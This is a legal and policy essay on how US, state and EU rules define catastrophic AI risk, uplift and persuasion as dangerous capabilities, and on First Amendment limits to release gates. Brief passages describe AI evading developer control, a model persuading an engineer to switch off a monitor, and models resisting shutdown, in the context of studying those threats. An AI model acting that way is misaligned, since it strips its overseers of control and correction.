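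However, the bill does not define "cyber weapon", so this clause could revive the dispute over intrusion software, which showed how hard it is to separate weapons from defenders' tools. The minimum level of harm gives researchers some protection that the export rules lacked, because an exploit that demonstrates a flaw in one company's router will rarely threaten 51 people or $1 billion in property.

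The texts also differ on near misses. Developers must look for catastrophic risks before anyone is hurt, but the state laws require some incident reports only after harm occurs. In those states, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, any unauthorised access to the weights would count.

### Causation and uplift

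"Materially contribute" requires a weaker causal link than "cause". Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for a particular act. If a terrorist could eventually have made a nerve agent without AI, a model that saved a year of work may not count as a cause under that test but may still have contributed materially. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a rival bill, used "caused or materially enabled" and set the casualty minimum at 100 people. Another Illinois bill required only a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which would probably cover more models than "material" does.

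None of these phrases specifies how much help is enough. The exclusion for harm involving other software does not clarify this, because it covers only cases where the model did not materially contribute, which the main definition already excludes. New York's act also lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible, but it does not specify how to divide responsibility between the developer and a criminal who used its model.

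Uplift offers a way to measure the contribution. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds with the baseline tools, and *m* the chance when the attacker also has the model. The uplift is *m* − *q*. If *N* people make an attempt each year and each success kills *D* people, the model adds this many expected deaths a year:

*N* × (*m* − *q*) × *D*

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack each year, a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, and the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model then adds 90 expected deaths a year, even though nearly every attempt still fails. No trial with 200 volunteers could detect a change that small, so evaluators have to measure the model's effect on easier tasks, such as single laboratory steps, and infer its effect on a whole attack.

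The result also depends on the baseline, which rises as public information and other models improve. Suppose novices had a 1% chance of completing some laboratory task in 2021, and five companies then released models in turn, each adding four percentage points. If regulators treat five points as material and compare each model with its predecessor, none of the five qualifies, even though together they raise the chance from 1% to 21%. If regulators instead compare each model with the 2021 baseline, the second model is eight points above it, so that model and every later one qualify.

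A fixed baseline eventually flags models that add little risk. A sixth model that only matched the fifth would still show 20 points of uplift, but if attackers could keep using the fifth, the benefit *B* of blocking the sixth would be close to zero in the comparison *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The best baseline therefore depends on the consequence. A fixed baseline suits a reporting duty, because officials need to know the total danger. A current baseline suits a decision to withhold a particular model, but it should include only help that nobody can withdraw. That covers a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, but not a rival's online service, because the rival could add safeguards or a regulator could restrict both services at once. Counting rivals' services would also let every company defend its release by pointing to the others.

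### What counts as public information

SB 53 names no baseline year, but its exclusion for public information provides part of a baseline. The law excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people can get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model of any size, trained on broad data. A developer can cite a textbook or a website but not a competitor's chatbot, so the baseline does not rise just because other models get better.

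Someone could get around this limit by posting a chatbot's answer on a public forum, since the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model. As people publish more AI-written text, information that one model can produce may become part of the public baseline for the next.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the exclusion and also makes public availability part of its weapons clause. This widens the definition in one respect. If a model watches a novice work and corrects one mistake after another, its help might not be "expert-level", since a laboratory technician might be able to do the same, but the novice could not get that help from a library.

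The new phrase may narrow the definition in another respect, because the weapons clause does not repeat the condition about foundation models. A company could argue that once a free chatbot offers some kind of help, that help is publicly available and no later model can meet the clause by offering it. Taken literally, the argument would even apply to a model's own help once the developer had released the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as covering assistance "not otherwise publicly available", which suggests that the sponsors meant other sources, but the word "otherwise" does not appear in the clause itself.

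The public-information exclusion is hardest to apply when a model assembles a dangerous answer from scattered public sources. For example, a model might combine steps from twelve published papers into one procedure for producing a toxin, putting them in the right order and correcting the errors. Every fact is public, but no single source contains the procedure. Courts would exclude the answer if they compared it with the public record fact by fact, but if they compared it as a whole, they would probably find nothing public in a substantially similar form.

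The wording favours comparing the whole answer, since "form" would add little if only the individual facts mattered. The purpose of the law also favours this reading, because a novice may not be able to choose the right twelve papers and resolve their contradictions. The State Department relied on a similar idea in the 1990s when it let Philip Karn export printed encryption code but not the same code on a disk. That precedent is also a warning, because the department used a small difference in convenience to restrict material that anyone could already read.

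The definition's other elements limit this danger. For example, a literature review on vaccines also has a form that its sources lack, but it rarely creates a material risk of mass casualties. The public-information exclusion covers only "information that a frontier model outputs", so it would not clearly protect a developer whose model also ordered the ingredients or ran the design software, even if the model relied only on published facts.

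### A riot, a panic and a fraud

A false rumour can lead to more than 50 deaths without meeting the definition. Suppose a user asks a model to write a story accusing a minority of poisoning a town's water, the story spreads, and 60 people die in a riot. The number of deaths is high enough, and the model's text may have contributed materially. But the list of causes excludes the case because the model did not help with a listed weapon or evade anyone's control, and a human directed its work.

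The answer is less certain if an unsupervised AI agent invents and spreads the rumour. Spreading a lie is not normally murder, although in many places a person who deliberately encourages a killing can be guilty of murder. Murder also requires a guilty state of mind, and the texts contain no guidance on how to find one when no human acted. If the agent had escaped its developer's control, the third cause, which covers any kind of conduct, would apply, so a definition that otherwise excludes harmful speech could cover a deadly rumour.

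Suppose a model writes a false report that a large bank has failed, and in the panic the bank's shares lose $20 billion in an afternoon. None of that loss counts under New York's law or the FRONTIER Act, because both exclude lost equity value. If customers then lose $2 billion in uninsured deposits, that loss probably does count, since "property" includes intangible property. The list of causes would still exclude the case, because a false report is neither a cyberattack nor theft unless someone uses it to take property.

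If an unsupervised agent broke into a news agency's account to publish the report, the cause would be a cyberattack, and the lost deposits could bring the case within the definition. The texts leave open whether a fall in the price of bonds or cryptocurrency is a "loss of" property, but they exclude only equity, which may imply that other lost value counts.

It is unclear whether a mass fraud would count as a single incident, because none of the definitions explains "incident". If an unsupervised agent cheated a million people out of $1,500 each over six months, it would take $1.5 billion. Prosecutors could call this one incident because one agent followed one plan, while the company could call it a million incidents because each victim paid separately. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act omitted the single-incident requirement, according to the Future of Privacy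 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). That draft would have covered this fraud, but it would also have let many small, separate losses count together as a catastrophe.

The same fraud probably falls outside the definition if a gang leader approves every message before the agent sends it, even though the victims lose just as much. The likely justification is that police can arrest the gang leader, whereas nobody is directing an unsupervised agent. Being able to arrest someone does not make the model less dangerous, though it is a reason to treat the criminals differently.

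### Wider definitions of harm

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a casualty minimum or a closed list of causes. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. The market impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

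This definition could cover the riot, the panic and both versions of the fraud, but only if the risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a small, old model could write the same rumour just as well, the developer of a new model could argue that the risk falls outside the definition. The EU text thus contains a rough uplift test, with a baseline that rises as the most advanced models improve.

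The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers the erosion of civil liberties. The senators see planning for extreme scenarios as one of the bill's strengths, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Planning for extreme scenarios is a good reason to include unlikely disasters, but including the erosion of civil liberties needs a separate argument.

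One such argument is that some of the worst political harms involve few deaths. A government could use AI to identify its critics and frighten them into silence without killing more than 50 people in one incident. SB 53 would not cover this harm because it is not among the causes the law lists, and the exclusion for lawful federal activity could also rule it out. Other harms accumulate slowly. If thousands of employers and public agencies build on the same model, a flaw that wrongly denies people jobs or benefits could affect millions, with no single incident to report.

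These arguments show that the harms are serious but give no way to measure them. Investigators can count casualties, but "erosion" has no unit and no obvious starting point. One official might find erosion in a model that refuses to write a campaign leaflet, and another in a model that writes a misleading one. The EU uses the same definition to make companies study and reduce risks and to let officials restrict models. Its breadth helps companies look for new dangers, but also gives the Commission more grounds to act.

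### The draft bill backed by Anthropic

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, by contrast, narrows the American definition further. According to three people with knowledge of the effort, whose account Reuters relays in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of one of three listed kinds. The table compares these conditions with the existing definitions of catastrophic risk.

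| Element | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | The same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damages |
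| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber | Biological |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Without such oversight, or through help with a cyber weapon | Listed as a cause |
| Unsupervised murder, assault, extortion or theft | Covered | Covered | Not listed |
| Evading control | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the model evades its developer |

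The draft would therefore not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve gas, or an unsupervised agent that committed a billion-dollar fraud without a cyberattack. Its reported wording on cyberattacks does not require the model to act without human oversight, so it may be broader than the state laws on this point and could cover the attack on the hospitals.

*Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (Tom's Hardware) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". In that framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. It asked developers to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The October draft's reported grounds for blocking a model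 omit automated research. The framework also listed one possible ground for restricting a model as an evaluation that found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite safeguards. It mentioned imminence only as a reason to speed up lawsuits or to allow temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

The definition of "imminent" could matter more than the choice of weapons. Suppose a model gives someone the missing steps for a biological weapon in March, but the attack is not possible until November. If "imminent" means that deaths are about to happen, officials could not act until it was nearly too late. If it means that the capability is ready for use, they could act in March. The FRONTIER Act, which also relies on imminence for its emergency orders, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording allows early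 action, because a risk can be present months before the harm. But it does little to limit the power to issue those orders, because almost any catastrophic risk that exists is "present".

A narrow trigger suits a power to block models because a mistaken block can do so much damage. It also benefits Anthropic, whose models the government could otherwise restrict on wider grounds. Every American text in the table sets the same casualty threshold, although that number has drawn most of the attention. The drafts differ on which weapons count, whether harm is excluded when a human criminal is involved, and how soon the harm must occur.

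## Persuasion and political influence as dangerous capabilities

American definitions of catastrophic risk leave out most harm caused by changing people's minds, but the EU's code of practice and Google's safety policy include it. Of all the capabilities on such lists, persuasion is the closest to speech, because the same text can be harmful in one case and protected in another. A resident who writes to the local newspaper to oppose a new dam is engaging in ordinary politics. If a foreign intelligence service sends the same letter under the name of an invented resident, it is running a covert influence operation. The two cases differ only in who wrote the letter, what the writer hid and how many similar letters went out.

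The same text can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, whether it is a persuasive letter or instructions for making a nerve agent. But the letter works only if readers accept its argument, so a test of a model's persuasiveness partly measures how good its arguments are.

### From a research list to release rules

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, included persuasion and political strategy in an early list of dangerous capabilities. The persuasion entry covered models "effective at shaping people's beliefs". The political strategy entry covered the planning and social understanding needed to "gain and exercise political influence". One example was scoring highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs, which a good foreign correspondent might also do. This breadth did little harm because the list was a guide to what developers should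 test. The paper also warned that testing a model reveals less about risks that depend heavily on social, political and economic forces outside it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated models from "low" to "critical" in each category and barred the release of any model that still rated above "medium" in any category after safeguards. A model was critical for persuasion if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests.

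The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. The framework tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as "severe", a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", such as standards and laws for labelling the origin of content. It would handle the rest by investigating misuse and through product rules, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying.

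This reasoning is consistent, since a manipulated election rarely kills thousands of people directly. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, as saying that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the need for a response from society did not let OpenAI "off the hook", and pointed to the old critical threshold. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could presumably talk soldiers or laboratory staff into helping with an attack, which would meet any test of severity. OpenAI could also have put persuasion in the "Research Categories" it created for capabilities that fail its criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, as it did with nuclear and radiological weapons.

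The EU took the opposite course. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers the most advanced models, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines the risk as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". The stated reason is that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

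The definition relies on the word "distortion" to separate this risk from ordinary campaigning, since political parties also try to persuade large populations. An appendix is even looser, listing "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as a possible source of systemic risk without distinguishing honest argument from lying.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way likely to cause extra harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google will release a model above the threshold only after reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

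The severe-harm condition keeps most campaigning outside Google's threshold. The rest of the wording gives less guidance, because the glossary circularly explains harmful manipulation as the misuse of "high manipulative capabilities" and Google itself identifies the high-stakes contexts. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. Google also advises against costly extra security for models that reach the threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

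In May 2026, OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its policies for legal reasons. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

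That position is hard to reconcile with the EU code, which lets signatories omit measurable tiers only for risks it does not name. The published document is a summary, though, so the full version that OpenAI gives the EU may contain tiers. The legal requirement restored a category that OpenAI had judged unsuitable, but did not provide a way to measure the risk.

OpenAI may change its rules again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 update. On that date, a model's persuasiveness could delay its release under Google's policy or the EU code, but not under the Preparedness Framework.

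### What the experiments measured

Two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots appeared in December 2025. One, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*), tested 19 language models in experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers compared participants' agreement with those positions to that of control groups.

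Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point on average, although personalised targeting features prominently in the EU definition. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

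In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Among about 2,300 Americans, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect that earlier research had found for television and online advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

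These are strong results about attitudes in a study, but they do not show what would happen in an election, because participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and heard no reply from the other side. Suppose a state has 5 million voters and a campaign gets 2% of them, or 100,000 people, to finish such a conversation. If 3% of those people switch from the rival candidate, 3,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 6,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race, and a rival with a similar chatbot could cancel much of the effect.

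Suppose instead that half the voters already use a general chatbot, and its owner secretly biases its answers toward one side. Even if only 1 in 200 of those users switches, 12,500 votes change sides and the margin moves by half a percentage point. This second chatbot is one-sixth as persuasive per conversation as the first, but it has about four times the effect because it reaches 25 times as many people. A capability test measures persuasiveness but not reach, so it would rate the second chatbot as less persuasive without showing its larger effect. Both sets of figures are invented.

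Some newer tests use models in place of people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that recent models reversed an attitude in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts. However, its definition covers shifts in "human or model opinions", so these rates are a poor guide to real voters, who, unlike simulated ones, may consult friends or have a lifelong loyalty to a party. The previous edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), described tests with human participants and tests in which one model played an influencer and another played a voter.

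The 2026 edition also treats any significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". A model that talked someone out of a conspiracy theory with accurate evidence would therefore raise its risk score.

In March, Google DeepMind (2026) published a study design that comes closer to separating honest persuasion from manipulation. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the person to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer people, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards they measure the attitude again and observe what the participant does. The study measures both whether manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity). A model that changes many minds through honest argument could score differently from one that does so through false urgency or flattery. According to Axios'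 *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google had already developed tests with human participants when it introduced the category.

### Should persuasiveness delay or block a release?

The argument for a gate combines the finding that chatbots can change political attitudes with three assumptions: that someone could use this ability to cause severe harm, that more capable models would make the harm substantially worse, and that withholding a model would work better than acting after its release.

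The experiments provide good evidence that AI models can change people's attitudes. The argument that these changes could lead to severe harm is weaker, given the limits on reach, but supporters of treating persuasion as a dangerous capability have two good replies. A few hundred votes can decide a national election, as they did in Florida in 2000. An attacker may also need to persuade only one person, such as a military commander or a central banker, which is why the EU definition mentions high-stakes decision-makers. Neither large study tested persuasion aimed at such people.

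The assumption about more capable models has the most direct evidence against it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training and instructions generally affected persuasiveness more than a model's size did, and that training could make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. If an attacker can download and retrain a small model, withholding a frontier model averts little harm, so *B* would be close to zero in the comparison *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). Supporters can answer that the study tested models from 2025 and that a later one might persuade in ways no small model can match. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not show that any current model should be withheld.

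Google thinks the harm would develop slowly, which suggests that companies could often respond after release. OpenAI, for example, can close the accounts of people running an influence operation. But nobody can monitor a model that runs on an attacker's computers, and a country cannot easily rerun an election after discovering interference. The case for acting before release is therefore strongest for downloadable models, whose release is also the hardest to reverse.

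Opponents of a gate argue that evaluators cannot separate manipulation from good argument. Measuring a model's methods as well as its results answers much of this objection. Cohen (2023), in a critique of the EU's proposed AI Act, identifies hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as two defining features of manipulation. Evaluators can look for both, for example by checking whether a model pretends to be a neutral adviser or times its appeals for when a user is lonely. But the threshold would then concern deception and exploitation, and persuasiveness would determine only how much damage they could do.

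A second objection, separate from constitutional limits on speech rules, is that whoever sets the threshold gains some control over political tools. Incumbents already have staff and press coverage, so blocking a cheap, persuasive model could hurt challengers more than incumbents. Supporters reply that a threshold can treat shifts in opinion to the left and to the right the same. But someone still has to choose the topics. An official could classify immigration as a high-stakes context and taxation as an ordinary one, and so restrict a model that was unusually good at arguing about immigration.

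Opponents also point out that other laws already punish fraud, threats and some covert foreign campaigning. Those laws don't restrict persuasion itself, but they mostly apply after the harm is done, and foreign intelligence officers rarely appear in court. Companies and social media platforms can partly make up for these limits by removing fake accounts.

On this evidence, a duty to test models' persuasive ability and report the results is easy to justify, because it is a small burden and would reveal a sudden jump in that ability. OpenAI gave up that warning when it stopped tracking the category. A power to block a release because of persuasiveness alone is much harder to justify, since it would restrict lawful argument while attackers could turn to smaller models.

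### Narrower substitutes

A narrower definition could name the conduct that makes influence wrongful. There are at least four candidates:

1. Covert impersonation at scale, in which one operator runs many invented people who appear to be independent.
2. Deception about identity, in which a speaker lies about who or what is speaking.
3. Coercion, which uses threats to leave someone with no acceptable alternative.
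4. Fraud, which uses lies to obtain money or property.

A candidate's staff could use a model to draft speeches that the candidate delivers. A health ministry could use the same model to run a chatbot, openly labelled as the ministry's, that encourages hesitant parents to vaccinate their children. A foreign intelligence service could use it to run 5,000 social media accounts that pose as local voters and post complaints, most of them true, about crime and road repairs.

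| Definition | Campaign speechwriter | Public-health chatbot | Foreign covert operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shift attitudes | Covered if the model writes well enough | Covered if the model persuades enough parents | Missed if the model is only an average writer |
| Covert impersonation at scale | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Deception about identity | Not covered, unless ghostwriting counts | Not covered | Covered |
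| Coercion | Not covered | Not covered | Missed, unless the accounts threaten people |
| Fraud | Not covered, unless the speeches deceive donors | Not covered | Usually missed, since nobody loses money |

The broad definition can include too much and too little. It covers the speechwriter because the speeches are persuasive, and it may miss the covert operation because 5,000 dull posts can create a false impression of public opinion even if none of them is persuasive. Google's severe-harm condition would probably exclude the first two users. Without that condition, the ministry's chatbot could fit the wording closely, since it is meant to change beliefs and behaviour on a matter of life and death. OpenAI's product rule against political campaigning would probably stop the speechwriter, even though persuasion is no longer a tracked category.

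Coercion and fraud are the easiest to define because courts have long experience with both. Those definitions cover a model that writes blackmail messages or impersonates a bank, but not most political operations.

Deception about identity covers the foreign service but could also cover people with good reasons to hide who they are. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers under the name "Publius", and a dissident may need a false name to stay out of prison. A narrower rule would prohibit a model from claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks. That would protect the parents talking to the ministry's chatbot, but not the readers of the 5,000 accounts, who may never think to ask.

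A definition based on covert impersonation at scale fits the three cases best. It excludes a lone pseudonymous writer, because the wrong is making one operator look like thousands of independent citizens. It also applies to good and bad causes alike, so it would cover the health ministry if the ministry created 5,000 fictional parents to praise the vaccine.

A capability threshold for running fake political accounts is difficult to define, because any model that can write dialogue for a novel can also write posts for an invented voter. A useful test would measure the harder task of keeping many false identities consistent and undetected. Evaluators could build a mock social network with human moderators, ask the model to run 500 accounts for 30 days, and count how many avoid removal compared with accounts run by existing software. The accounts could discuss an invented brand of shoes, so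 evaluators would not need to measure political opinions. Because this ability has some lawful uses, such as simulating a crowd for a game or training moderators, a high score would be a better reason to require safeguards than to impose a ban.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) addresses a different danger, that an AI system could use persuasion to weaken people's control over it. For example, a model might convince an engineer to switch off a monitor. The paper proposes tests that use both objective questions and questions about attitudes. In one variation, a misaligned model argues for the correct answer for bad reasons, to test whether a monitor can still detect the manipulation. A threshold based on this danger would not affect any of the three users in the table. The evidence is still preliminary. The initial experiments involved only language models, and the experts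 surveyed disagreed about which scenarios were most dangerous, partly because they disagreed about how well persuasion works in different settings.

None of these substitutes clearly covers the owner who secretly instructs a popular chatbot to slant its answers. The chatbot doesn't invent fake citizens, threaten anyone or take money, and it truthfully describes itself as an AI, yet it could have more influence than the foreign service's accounts because so many people use it. The EU's definition might cover it, since users could not reasonably detect the influence. But the danger comes from the number of users and the hidden instruction, which a much less capable model could also follow. A rule requiring companies to disclose such instructions would address this case more directly than a capability threshold.

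## Free-speech law as an outer limit

A capability threshold for persuasion would face legal obstacles that a threshold for pathogen design might not. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts have developed several tests for applying it. It binds only government bodies, such as Congress, states and federal agencies, so OpenAI and Google can define dangerous capabilities however they like when deciding whether to release their own models. A definition that passes every test can still be a poor one, because judges decide only whether a rule is lawful.

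### The main tests

Courts strike down a law as vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if officials have no clear standards for enforcing it. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a case about a demonstration outside a high school. It upheld the city's ban on noise that "disturbs" a school, because the effect on lessons gave the word a definite meaning. A minimum number of casualties similarly gives "severe harm" a definite meaning in an AI law. A power to block "unsafe" models without such a measure would be easier to challenge as vague.

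A clear law can still be overbroad if it covers too much protected speech. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because it covered a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its legitimate uses. Congress had meant to stop videos of people crushing small animals, but its wording also covered hunting videos. The Court refused to rely on the government's promise to prosecute only extreme cruelty. Courts would probably also refuse to rely on officials' promises to apply a broad capability definition sensibly.

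Content discrimination means treating speech differently because of its topic or message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town had stricter rules for signs directing people to church services than for political signs. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, under which a rule is constitutional only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Viewpoint discrimination, which favours one side of a debate, is even harder to defend. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court held that a city cannot single out views it dislikes, even when it bans speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

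The Supreme Court set the test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The release of a general-purpose model would almost never meet this test, because the developer has no particular crime in mind and any attack may be months away.

However, *Brandenburg* covers advocacy, which is different from technical instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession an AI developer would not make. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a similar claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan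 an attack at Florida State University.

A further set of rules applies when people need a licence before they can speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censorship scheme needs three safeguards:

1. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, instead of making the exhibitor prove that it is protected.
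2. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period.
3. The court must decide promptly.

These safeguards do not apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit system for large park events because it applied regardless of what the organisers wanted to say. Such a system still needs clear standards and access to a court.

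Two of the proposals for blocking AI models differ on these points. Anthropic's June framework comes close to *Freedman*, because its temporary restrictions need a court's approval to last. The Senate draft, as reported, could leave it to developers to sue while the model stays off the market.

Even a duty to disclose information can raise free-speech questions, because it compels a company to speak. xAI argued that California's law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data was unconstitutionally vague (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). In March 2026 a federal judge found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on any ground, including vagueness and free speech (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, and Lawfare expects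 that the level of scrutiny the court applies will affect other AI transparency laws.

### When security justified a limit on expert advice

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal security law that restricted speech because of its content. The law made it a crime to give groups that the US government lists as terrorist organisations "expert advice or assistance", including advice based on specialised knowledge. An American group wanted to teach one of these organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law.

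The Court accepted, six to three, that even peaceful advice could free a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. It also deferred to the government's judgement of those dangers. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack. They favour restricting dangerous models, and they think a court would extend this reasoning to AI that helps people make biological weapons.

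The comparison works well for the wording, since "expert advice" resembles the "expert-level" assistance in California's SB 53, but less well for a public release. The law in *Holder* covered only help given to, or coordinated with, groups that the government had already named, and it left everyone free to speak independently in their favour. Blocking the release of a general-purpose model would withhold help from millions of people because a few unknown users might misuse it. *Holder* therefore supports a ban on serving listed groups more firmly than a ban on releasing a model to anyone.

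### Is a release gate a prior restraint?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The argument that a gate on AI models is also a prior restraint has three premises:

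1. Releasing a model's weights or its outputs is expression.
2. Users have a right to receive that expression.
3. The gate stops it in advance.

The rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to communicate with one another. Nobody reads a model's weights that way. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, but think the First Amendment probably does protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

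A court could uphold a gate even if it decided weights were partly expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that computer code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary. The reply to the prior-restraint argument rests largely on this case, because the same reasoning would allow a model to be restricted for its ability to break into hospital networks.

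**Outputs as expression.** The argument is stronger for a chatbot's answers, which people read. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court indicated that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, draws on that ruling to argue for protecting language models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, similarly compares a developer choosing training data and guardrails to a newspaper editor. (Barthold has since joined NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case.)

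*Moody* does not settle the matter, because in a separate opinion Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a decision left to AI involves enough human choice to count as expression. Lower courts are reading the case narrowly. In August 2026 a federal judge in California declined to block a state law restricting personalised feeds, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one.

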